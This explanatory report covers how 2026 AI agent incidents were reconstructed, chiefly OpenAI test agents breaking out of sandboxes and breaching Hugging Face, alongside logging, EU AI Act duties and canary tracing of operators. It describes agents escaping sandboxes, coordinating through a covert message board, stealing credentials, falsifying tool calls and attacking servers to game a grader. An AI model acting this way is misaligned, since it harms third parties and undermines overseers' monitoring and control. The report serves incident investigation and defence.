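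The amount of proof needed also depends on the decision. A developer who learns that "make test" read a secret key and led to an unexplained upload should replace the key immediately, since a possible leak is reason enough. Accusing the agent's operator of sending the key out would require evidence that the upload contained it.

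## How were real agent incidents in 2026 reconstructed?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. Nobody had planned the attack, so investigators, unlike DARPA's analysts, had no list of correct steps to check their findings against. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a group of outside researchers each reconstructed the attack from different records.

### The attack on Hugging Face

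The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which a model must break into software through a specified vulnerability. The model proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its products use. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

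Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct route to the internet. But all the sandboxes could fetch software packages from Artifactory, a storage service that OpenAI ran for them. On 8 July, agents began to use Artifactory as a message board by creating folders whose names were messages. They also exploited flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet.

On 9 July, agents took over a sandbox that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open without a login and used it as a base. The next day, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. On 11 July, agents uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's servers expose internal files and, later that day, run the agents' commands. By the time Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, the agents had run code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets,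 taken credentials for its internal systems and copied four private code repositories.

### What Hugging Face recovered

Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a system in which a language model sorts through security alerts. Several related alerts together revealed the intrusion.

Hugging Face's best evidence was some of the agents' own logs, which it retrieved from the Modal customer's sandbox while stopping the attack. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later summary of about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters. The first dates from 02:28 on 9 July and the last from 14:14 on 13 July (all times here are UTC). Hugging Face's animated replay of the attack, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, lists exactly 17,613 actions and divides them into nine phases.

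Hugging Face worked out which shell commands the entries in the sandbox's logs represented. It then checked its own platform logs, including those from the machines that process datasets, for matching evidence of what the commands did. The agents had encrypted many of their payloads and split them into pieces. Hugging Face could decipher most of these, but not all.

Hugging Face used language models for much of the analysis. It first tried leading commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the material was full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company again. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days, but its disclosure gives no error rate.

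The reconstruction covers only the actions Hugging Face could recover. The agents had administrator rights on the sandbox that supplied the logs, so they could have deleted or changed entries before anyone copied them. Hugging Face's platform logs can be used to check the commands that reached its own servers, but not what the agents did elsewhere.

Hugging Face also learned little from the logs about who was attacking. On 16 July, it wrote that it did not know which model was behind the attack. Even in its later summary, written after OpenAI had come forward, it described the attacker as a single agent. Transcripts at OpenAI showed that about 700 agents had taken part.

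### What the transcripts added

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined those transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices in July and August. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board.

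Most of the entries were file fragments, because agents had to spread each file across hundreds or thousands of folder names. Wijk and colleagues identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 ordinary messages, from roughly 1,200 agents.

The first transcripts the researchers received were very incomplete. OpenAI initially provided about 80, then 200 more, which it selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A later check suggested that this set covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied transcripts from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board's location. The researchers could follow the agents' joint projects from beginning to end only with this larger set.

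#### How much was missing?

To test the larger set, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI analyst search the transcripts for the source of each one. It found the exact tool call for 93 messages. For six more, it found the agent but not the action, in some cases because the transcript ended too early or because a reset of the agent's container had erased part of it. It could not find an author for the remaining message.

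Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained slightly over 90% of it. Most transcripts had small gaps.

Any investigator with two overlapping records could use this test. But with a sample of only 100 messages, the true share of traceable messages could plausibly be between about 86% and 97%. OpenAI also chose the transcripts because they mentioned the board, and the 100 messages came from the board too. If an agent attacked Hugging Face without using the board, its transcript would be missing and the test would not reveal the gap.

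#### When did each action happen?

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues estimated the action times from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example by running a command that prints the date and time. If an agent saw the time at 10:00 and then at 10:10, with nine steps in between, they spaced them evenly across the ten minutes.

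They tested the method by hiding known times and predicting them from their neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of predictions were within five minutes. The worst prediction was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so errors are probably larger in parts of a transcript where known times are sparse.

These estimates agree with the list of events in OpenAI's report on two important steps. Both put the discovery of the Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 on 10 July and the first command on Hugging Face's servers at about 16:00 on 11 July.

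The accounts agree less well on when the Modal customer's sandbox was taken over. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach reports that Hugging Face recovered a command run with administrator rights at 04:01 on 9 July on an outside sandbox, apparently the same one. OpenAI dates the first execution of any code there to 08:30 and the first confirmed administrator access to 11:34. Hugging Face had logs from the sandbox itself, so its earlier time is probably more accurate, unless the sandbox's clock was wrong.

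#### Could the researchers trust the records and their analysts?

About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls, though all the ones Wijk and colleagues found were small tests. Agents also tried to edit or delete messages on the board, but the researchers saw none succeed.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), far more than three people could read in six days. The researchers therefore relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI supplied. These analyst agents wrote well over a thousand pages, but they made errors that the researchers did not notice for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls.

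GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying to them, but they could not rule it out. Hugging Face avoided this conflict of interest only by luck, because it chose GLM-5.2 before learning which models had attacked it.

OpenAI set the period the inquiry covered, agreed on its seven questions with the researchers, and could redact the findings. The agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems fell outside that period. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they point out.

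#### Why did the agents attack?

The transcripts were most useful for establishing a motive. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted records of other test runs on Hugging Face, which they hoped would show how a grader would judge their flags. Agents on the board had already worked out how to calculate the flags, so they had no need to steal them, but they assumed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. Hugging Face believed instead that the attacker wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's report describes the attack in the same way.

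The agents were wrong about the grader. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI did not check transcripts, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

This account fits the evidence better because it explains why agents kept attacking after they had the answers. A model's stated reasons can be incomplete, but the agents also wrote about the grader in messages to one another, which provides a second source. Neither Hugging Face's logs nor a list of system calls could have revealed the mistaken assumption.

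### OpenAI's alerts before and after the attack

OpenAI had signs of trouble before the attack. Its report describes three alerts.

| Date | What raised the alert | What OpenAI's responders did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool detected a scan for open network ports in the research environment | Linked the scan to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board, but advised that the test did not have to stop |
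| 5 July | Monitoring systems raised an alert after agents' heavy use had made Artifactory unavailable | Found an unauthorised user and add-ons that could run commands, then took Artifactory offline and rebuilt it |
| 19 July | The security tool detected unusual requests to identity systems from accounts associated with Artifactory | Stopped ExploitGym and began the inquiry that led to Hugging Face |

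OpenAI's timeline includes no alert between 5 and 19 July, so the company apparently did not notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Yet it had transcripts in which the agents described what they were doing. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of some models, but mainly those its own staff used for coding.

More recording alone would not have prevented this. In late May, an internal team had seen agents use the message board and reach the internet, and the 27 June responders had found the board again. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know in early July that the board existed or why it mattered.

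OpenAI now plans to monitor reasoning and tool calls wherever a model has access to tools, and to page staff at any hour about the most serious alerts. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents wrote so openly about their plans. But OpenAI made this assessment with hindsight, and the report gives no false-alarm rate.

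OpenAI also promises a common standard for monitoring networks, identities and the systems that control its machines, along with more sensors on the machines, which should detect events such as a program gaining extra rights. These sensors are the closest thing in the plan to kernel recording, but OpenAI describes them as a way to raise alerts. In the report, OpenAI does not specify which events the sensors will store, for how long, or whether an investigator could match those events to a transcript.

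### How the two companies identified the attacker

When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it had a detailed record of the attack but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI had the attackers' transcripts but did not know that they had attacked Hugging Face. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems and did not point to Hugging Face. While investigating it, responders found that agents had been keeping files in an account on an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted the company.

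Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because its attacker had taken them. It had also found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

The same credentials, server address and storage account appeared in both inquiries, which would be hard to explain if there had been two unrelated attackers. Each of these matches would have been weaker evidence alone. Some of the credentials the agents used had been exposed on the internet, so other people could have had them too. An attacker who had broken into OpenAI might also have left traces of its server's address. The transcripts later confirmed the link.

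The two companies' records also helped establish that data had left Hugging Face. In one case, an agent encrypted a 16 MB private archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. An investigator who saw only that dataset would have found five unreadable files. In another case, OpenAI could confirm the transfer directly because its records showed a 731 MB private file arriving in its own research environment on 12 July.

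An organisation can sometimes trace an incident to its own agents without hearing from a victim. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a case at the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a cybersecurity test and traced the incident to the agents under test. OpenAI might have been able to do the same, because its agents reached the internet through the company's own Artifactory server.

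### An inquiry with only public records

*Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, September 2026) describes findings by the research group Transluce about other OpenAI agents, whose targets included Australian government sites and the University of New Mexico. Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, then spent 48 hours investigating this activity using only public data. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, which cover March to September.

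The agents had probably received ordinary research tasks, such as finding health or trade statistics. When they could not get the data directly, they used public web services to fetch it. One of these, urlquery, opens a link in a browser and can publish a report of what happened, including the page's title and a screenshot. Agents could put the data they wanted in the page's title and then read it in the report. Majid and colleagues drew much of their evidence from these reports and from requests preserved by a web archive.

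The investigators found that agents had reached unfinished test versions of several websites, including that of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Some of these sites returned data, all of it public as far as the investigators know. They also found attempts to open hidden configuration files and to trick a US Department of Education database into returning extra records, but no evidence that these attempts succeeded. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, reports that 55 sites were targeted.

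Majid and colleagues could not rule out that agents had accessed sensitive data, because records of some of the agents' methods were erased or inaccessible. These methods included trying to create accounts with scanning services and using temporary email addresses. The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026) adds that Asymmetric could not determine whether the agents had covered their tracks deliberately.

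Records can also disappear for unrelated reasons. In June, an agent posted a message on a public wiki asking for help with the Australian health data. The site's administrator later deleted the message, and investigators could read it only because somebody had saved a copy.

Public traces also leave out most of what happened before and after a request. A scan report can show that urlquery opened a page, but not what task the agent had received or what it did with the result. The website's own log would probably lack this information too, because it would record urlquery as the visitor. OpenAI's transcripts might contain it, but Asymmetric did not have them.

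Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had found a way around repeated refusals on a Medicare site and gained unauthorised access to non-public files. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reports that archived versions of the site's code directed visitors to an address that required no login. The agent may therefore have evaded a block or followed the site's own directions. A list of its requests and the site's replies might show which happened, but neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs by 25 September.

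### Analysis: what kernel records could have added

OpenAI's report does not describe any record of system calls from the agents' sandboxes. We can therefore only infer what such a record would have added, using the design of the sandboxes and tests of kernel recorders elsewhere.

Each agent run had its own container, so a recorder could have used the container to assign each event to the right run, as King, Zhang and colleagues did in their tests. The recorder would have timestamped every event, so investigators would not have needed to estimate when actions happened from occasional clock readings. They could also have checked each tool call against the program that actually ran, which would have exposed many false entries in the transcripts.

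A recorder on the host could have kept events that a container reset erased, if it sent them to another machine quickly enough. It could also have captured programs that kept running after an agent's transcript ended. Some agents left behind scripts meant to post reports to the message board when the grader ran, after the agent had stopped. Those reports appear on the board, but the agent's transcript ended too early to show the script sending them.

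At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same time, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them, but they don't know which. Kernel records of processes and the signals they received might also have shown what ended each run, at least if the cause was on the same machine.

Recording system events in every sandbox would have taken considerable storage, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If each sandbox produced as many events as the Linux machine in DARPA's first exercise, 10,000 sandboxes would generate about 25 TB of compressed records a day. The actual volume would probably be lower, since agents spend much of their time waiting for a model. OpenAI could not have saved space by recording only the agents that joined the attack, because it did not know in advance which ones would.

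At Hugging Face, a kernel recorder could have shown a data-processing program opening files it had no reason to read, and later starting a shell. Elastic later matched stages of the attack to alert rules it already sells, which suggests that the events were recognisable. The match does not show how often the same rules would interrupt ordinary work. A recorder would have missed some of the attack. One malicious dataset made a server return extra data from its own memory, which would not have required a separate system call to read.

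#### Compromised hosts

Kernel records are reliable only if the kernel and recorder are intact. On 9 July, two agents separately gained administrator rights on the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. If the recorder had been inside that machine, the agents could have stopped it or altered its output two days before the first intrusion at Hugging Face.

A recorder outside the virtual machine, like the one King and Chen used for BackTracker, could have kept recording. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, which would make such a recorder possible. Even this recorder would not have been completely safe from the agents. On 19 July, agents exploited a flaw in the Linux kernel to take control of a host machine, and the same day they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security tool. OpenAI does not report that they used these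 credentials to interfere with the sensors, but once an agent can reach a recorder's credentials, the recorder's later logs of that agent are unreliable.

#### Shared services

System calls alone would not have shown which agents influenced which others through the message board. A recorder in a sandbox could have shown that the agent contacted Artifactory, and a recorder on Artifactory's machine could have shown one program reading and writing on behalf of everyone. An investigator would have to assume that each agent could have influenced every agent that used the board after it. Among 1,200 agents, there are about 1.4 million possible pairs of sender and receiver.

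Wijk and colleagues could be much more specific because they had the text. In a random sample of 30 agents, they found that nine had received assignments from one coordinating agent, either directly or through others. A provenance graph would probably have linked the coordinator to nearly all 30, since most would have read the board after the coordinator posted there.

Account names would have been little help in telling the agents apart, because many agents shared one Artifactory login until early July and could use parts of the service without logging in after that. Investigators would have needed the names that agents gave themselves in messages, or an identifier that OpenAI assigned to each run and Artifactory recorded with every request.

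#### Borders between organisations

The route from OpenAI to Hugging Face passed through other organisations' machines. Records from an OpenAI sandbox would have stopped at the connection to Artifactory, and those from Artifactory's machine at the connection to the next outside address. King, Mao and colleagues' method for joining the logs of several machines would have required records from every machine on the route, including the Modal customer's sandbox.

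Inside Hugging Face, the agents controlled the captured servers indirectly, through a public dataset. They placed commands in the dataset, and a script on each server checked for new ones every five seconds and uploaded the results to the same dataset. A backward search from the script would lead to the dataset and then to whichever account had written to it, which could belong to an innocent user whose credentials the agents had found.

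Hugging Face traced some of the activity across this border by retrieving logs from the agents' base, and the two companies traced the rest by comparing credentials, a server address and an account name. They could have made that comparison without any kernel events. If Hugging Face already knew the storage account's name on 16 July, sharing it with other companies that day might have let OpenAI find its own agents' traces several days sooner.

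## What do accountability rules require an investigation to show?

OpenAI and Hugging Face compared credentials, a server address and an account name, and from these established which company's agents had carried out the July attack. Deciding who is responsible for harm requires a longer chain of evidence, from the effect to a process, a tool call, the agent session, the operator that deployed the agent, and finally the person or firm that authorised the action.

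No single record covers the whole chain. The table applies the chain to the running example, in which an agent ran "make test", a test program read a secret key, and an upload service later sent out the program's report.

| Link | Record that best supports it | What may remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Effect to process | Operating-system events | Whether the upload contained the key |
| Process to tool call | A launcher's record of each call, or a match between two logs | Whether a match is correct |
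| Tool call to session | Tool-call log or transcript | Whether somebody edited the file |
| Session to operator | The model provider's account records | Whether somebody else was using the account |
| Operator to the person or firm that authorised the action | Permission decisions, company policies, contracts | Whether permission to run tests covered everything the tests did |

Even if every link were certain, that would not settle who was to blame. An attacker might have added the harmful step to the build script months earlier. The developer might have written it, knowing that it read the key. Or the company might have left a key on a machine where its own policy forbade one. The operating system would record the same events between 14:10 and 14:25 in all three cases, though they differ in what each person knew, was permitted to do and had a duty to prevent. Evidence of those differences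 is in messages, policies and the history of the code.

### The authorisation gap

The user who requests a task, the model that chooses an action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may be four separate parties. The service can check that a credential is valid, but that doesn't establish that the user delegated this particular action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an authorisation gap.

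In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't tell it that the user allowed only reading. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment service accepts its request.

Every log in this case could be accurate. The payment service's log would identify the finance agent, and the finance agent's transcript would contain an instruction from the first agent. An investigator would have to trace that instruction back to the email and compare it with the user's request to discover that nobody with the authority to approve the payment had approved it.

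Surapani and colleagues distinguish a delegation graph, which records who passed authority to whom, from a provenance graph, which records where information came from and where it could go. An operating-system recorder supplies part of the provenance graph but very little of the delegation graph.

They also review proposals for tokens that carry the delegation. Each agent that passes on a task restricts the token further, for example by adding a time limit or a permitted recipient. In the invoice example, the finance agent would have received a read-only token, and the payment service would have refused it. The token would also give an investigator a record of each step in the delegation.

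These proposals come from a few early sources. Nobody has settled how to describe a task precisely enough for machines and clearly enough for people. A token may also remain valid after the task it was issued for has ended. Separate permissions can combine to allow something nobody approved, such as reading a confidential file and then sending an ordinary email.

### Logging and reporting under the EU AI Act

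The EU's AI Act makes some of this record-keeping a legal duty, but mainly for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, for example in hiring or education (Annex III), or because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one (Annex I). An agent that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk. A coding agent that runs a project's tests usually would not be, so these duties probably wouldn't cover the running example.

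The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and offers it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system in use. The article specifies the log's contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

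The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. *Article 19*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, sets the same rule for providers. Other laws, particularly data-protection law, can change either period.

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A deployer that identifies a serious incident has to inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

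| Type of serious incident | Latest time for the provider's report, after the provider or deployer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Most incidents | 15 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

These deadlines are outer limits. In most cases the provider has to report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, it has to report as soon as it suspects a link. The first report may be incomplete, and the duty to make it begins well before anyone has proved what happened or who is to blame.

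After reporting, the provider must investigate. It must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For an agent, such changes could include deleting memory notes or installing a new version of the harness.

#### Which duties apply now?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the logging and retention duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product rules. The reporting duty still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

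On paper, a provider may have to report and investigate an incident more than a year before it has to build in the logging that investigators could use to explain it. It is less clear how far the reporting duty binds anyone today, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part of the Act.

The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office order a company to keep all data and documents needed to check its compliance. This power mainly concerns AI systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, so it probably covers agents such as Claude Code. An order could stop a company from deleting its transcripts, but it couldn't recover any already deleted.

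The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that the Act has a separate reporting duty for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. These providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Evidence of such deception would have to come largely from transcripts.

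### Would a tool-call log satisfy the EU's text?

Article 12 sets purposes for the log and requires a level of traceability that suits the system's intended use, but it doesn't mention tool calls, processes or system calls. Whether a tool-call log is enough therefore depends on what the agent's tools can do.

An agent that screens job applicants might have three narrow tools, which open an application, record a score and send a reply. A log of its tool calls, with their arguments and results, would probably satisfy the text, because each entry would identify the applicant and the outcome.

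Now suppose the agent can also write and run scripts, and uses one to rank 500 applicants. The log entry contains only the script's name and the word "succeeded". If the script had also opened a file of medical records, the entry wouldn't help anyone identify that risk, although identifying risks is the first purpose in Article 12. The provider would struggle to defend this log as sufficient, but could fill the gap without recording operating-system events, for instance by running scripts in a restricted environment that records each operation, as Agent libOS does.

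The retention duty is an even weaker basis for demanding system-level records. It covers logs that the high-risk AI system itself generates. If a company's security team installed a kernel recorder separately, the company could argue that it may delete the recorder's events after a day.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* also argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls fall short of the Act, but for a different reason. It attributes many serious failures to how people and AI systems work together, for example when roles are unclear or nobody exercises oversight, and calls for logs that cover these interactions. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly says that an organisation chart doesn't prove that human oversight exists. A named reviewer with the authority to decide, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally, would help to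 prove it. Neither Claude Code's automatic approvals nor kernel events would identify such a reviewer.

### A proposed incident report for agents

Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, are much more specific about what an investigation needs. Their proposal, published in September, draws on 23 experts from universities and industry and concerns security incidents, in which somebody attacks or compromises an agent. It treats an incident as a trajectory, meaning the whole sequence of steps that led to it. A report could include:

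- the agent's messages and reasoning text, and as much as possible of its context, which is all the text available to the model at each step
- everything the agent read from or wrote to its memory and outside data sources
- the tools it could have used, and those it did use, with arguments and responses
- any actions it took on the operating system
- the identity it used for each call, and the chain of delegation back to whoever started the task
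- the messages it exchanged with other agents

The report can identify data that the agent can't change by version number, but it needs a full copy of any memory the agent can write to. The request for full context would fill a gap, because OpenClaw had not saved its context and Gruber and Hilgert could only approximate it.

Under the proposal, an investigation would also describe how much autonomy the agent's design allowed and how much it had during the incident. At the low end of autonomy, an agent writes code that exposes private data, and a person presses "approve" before anyone uses it. At the high end, a user has let the agent run continuously, and it executes insecure code that nobody has looked at. Either incident could involve the same product, depending on which permissions the user had granted by then.

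The item on operating-system actions is the closest any of these rules or proposals comes to requiring system-level records. But Pustozerova and colleagues don't specify which events to record, and they name the semantic gap as an unsolved problem. They also don't test the list on an incident or settle which items should be compulsory.

#### When six months is too short

Pustozerova and colleagues warn that six months of logs may expire before anyone recognises a gradual attack. Suppose somebody plants a false note in an agent's memory on 10 January, and the agent first acts on it on 1 August. A company that kept its logs for exactly six months would have deleted the record of the planted note in July. Article 26 sets six months as a minimum and requires a period suited to the system's purpose, so a regulator could argue for longer, but a company that wants to delete its logs early will probably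 cite the six-month figure.

They also note that the Act's reporting duty depends on harm, not on whether an agent was compromised. If an attacker took control of an agent but caused none of the listed harms, Article 73 wouldn't require a report.

### Tracing an agent to its operator

An incident report is of little use for accountability if nobody knows whose agent it was. The victim can observe what an agent does, and the company hosting its model records the account behind each model call, but neither can easily match the actions to the account. Hugging Face had this problem for several days in July. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking the two with canaries, which are recognisable signals placed in material that the agent will read. When the harness sends that material to the model, the canaries enter the host's logs.

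1. An authorised body, such as a police unit or a platform's abuse team, places canaries where the agent will read them. In a conversation with a scam agent, it might mention an invented reference code.
2. It notes the time and sends the canaries, with a narrow time window, to each participating model host.
3. Each host searches its own logs from that window.
4. The host ranks the matching sessions. It can then warn or suspend the account holder, or give the results to the authorised body.

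Exact codes work well if the operator isn't trying to hide. In the tests, the search recovered every code planted in conversations and in server responses during hacking exercises. But an operator who wants to avoid detection can destroy the codes by using other software to rewrite incoming text before the model receives it.

For such cases, Chocron and colleagues use properties of meaning or structure, such as a caller's mood, a topic or a page's layout. A single property may appear in many sessions, so the authorised body secretly chooses a combination of k properties, and the host looks for sessions with at least m of them. The table gives results for k = 5. In targeted rewriting, the operator knows all the properties that could have been chosen but not which five were chosen.

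| Setting | m | Marked sessions found, no evasion | After general rephrasing | After targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The false matches would seriously weaken an accusation. If a host had 10,000 unrelated conversations in the time window, a rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 false matches alongside the real one. Requiring six of nine properties would reduce the false matches to about 20, but the search would then find only 79% of marked conversations. With these canaries, the protocol produces a list of accounts to examine but can't by itself identify an operator.

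An operator could also discard every input with enough suspicious properties. At the stricter setting, this would have discarded 84% of ordinary conversations, which would make most scams impractical. In conversations with nine planted properties, targeted rewriting removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers that an agent might need.

The tests used synthetic conversations rather than a real host's logs. For web pages and hacking exercises, the marked examples were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

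The protocol doesn't work for agents whose operators run the model on their own machines. It also requires an honest host, and in the Hugging Face attack the host and the operator were the same company. The authorised body normally has to reach the agent while it is still active, or predict what it will read next. It may be possible to search after an incident, because any long, unusual passage in the agent's input can serve as a canary. If the host still had its logs, a victim could supply the text of a distinctive page that its server had sent to the agent.

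A successful search identifies an account. The account may be stolen or belong to a company with hundreds of users, so investigators would still need other evidence to find the person who authorised the action.

### Evidence that others can check

Pustozerova and colleagues argue that companies should prepare to collect usable evidence throughout an agent's life, because legal proceedings may require evidence that others can verify. An accused operator should be able to check whether the records are genuine, who has handled them and how certain the conclusions are.

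Investigators usually protect a copied log by computing its hash, a short value that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file. If the hash is the same a year later, the copy hasn't changed. The hash can't show that the log was accurate before they copied it, so it doesn't replace tamper-evident logging.

The chain of custody is a record of who has held the evidence, when, and what they did with it. For agent incidents, it should also include how the records were selected. OpenAI's early selection of transcripts left out most of the relevant activity, so those files would have misled anyone who received them, even if every hash had matched. If investigators use language models in the analysis, they should keep the models' names, the instructions given to the models, and the original entries behind each conclusion.

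Investigators find it harder to state how uncertain their findings are. Pustozerova and colleagues cite *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 US Supreme Court decision under which judges consider, among other things, whether anyone has tested a technique and how often it is wrong. AgentSight, AgentLoupe and ExecWeave would all do badly on error rate, because their developers haven't measured how often the tools make false links with real agents.

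An investigator can still describe the evidence for each link in words. In the "make test" case, a careful investigator would write that the operating system recorded Python reading the key file, that only one recorded shell fitted the agent's tool call, and that nobody could determine whether the report contained the key. Calling the whole chain "90% likely" would wrongly imply that someone had measured that probability.

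### Secrets and employees in the record

A record that could answer all these questions would also be dangerous to keep. The proposed incident report includes authentication tokens, which a thief could use to access the same systems as the agent. Prompts and files may contain customers' data. If the developer and the agent share a login on a laptop, a recorder that covers every process also records the developer's own work. Recording only the agent's processes would be much less intrusive but would miss the upload service.

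Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Informing them doesn't justify recording everything workers do, and EU data-protection law separately requires companies to limit the personal data they collect.

Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who causes an incident to force the victim to disclose confidential information in the incident report. They recommend separating the evidence a company keeps from the smaller part it discloses. They also point to EU aviation rules, which make reporting compulsory but require identifying details to be removed and protect those who report from punishment. Without such protection, companies may report less.

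Hashing can make the stored record less dangerous. A recorder could keep a hash of the key file instead of its contents, and an investigator could later check whether a suspicious file was identical to it. But this check finds only exact copies. If the report contained the key and one other line, its hash would be different. Hashes of short or predictable data also offer little protection. A six-digit code has only a million possible values, and a computer can try them all almost immediately. A keyed hash, which also depends on a secret value stored elsewhere, prevents this as long as that value stays secret.

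Restricting access helps protect data that investigators need in readable form. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest different levels of detail for public reports, court cases and attempts to reproduce an incident. In the canary protocol, each host searches its own logs, so the authorised body doesn't receive unrelated conversations. The host also records every request. Such limits protect employees from outsiders more than from their employer, unless someone outside the security team must approve each search.

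Limited retention is the hardest of these protections to reconcile with an investigation, because six months may already be too short. A company could delete prompts and file contents after 30 days but keep process names, times, file identifiers and keyed hashes for a year. An investigator could still trace a harmful build step to the process that wrote it five months earlier, although the report itself would be gone. The remaining record would still show when each developer was at work.
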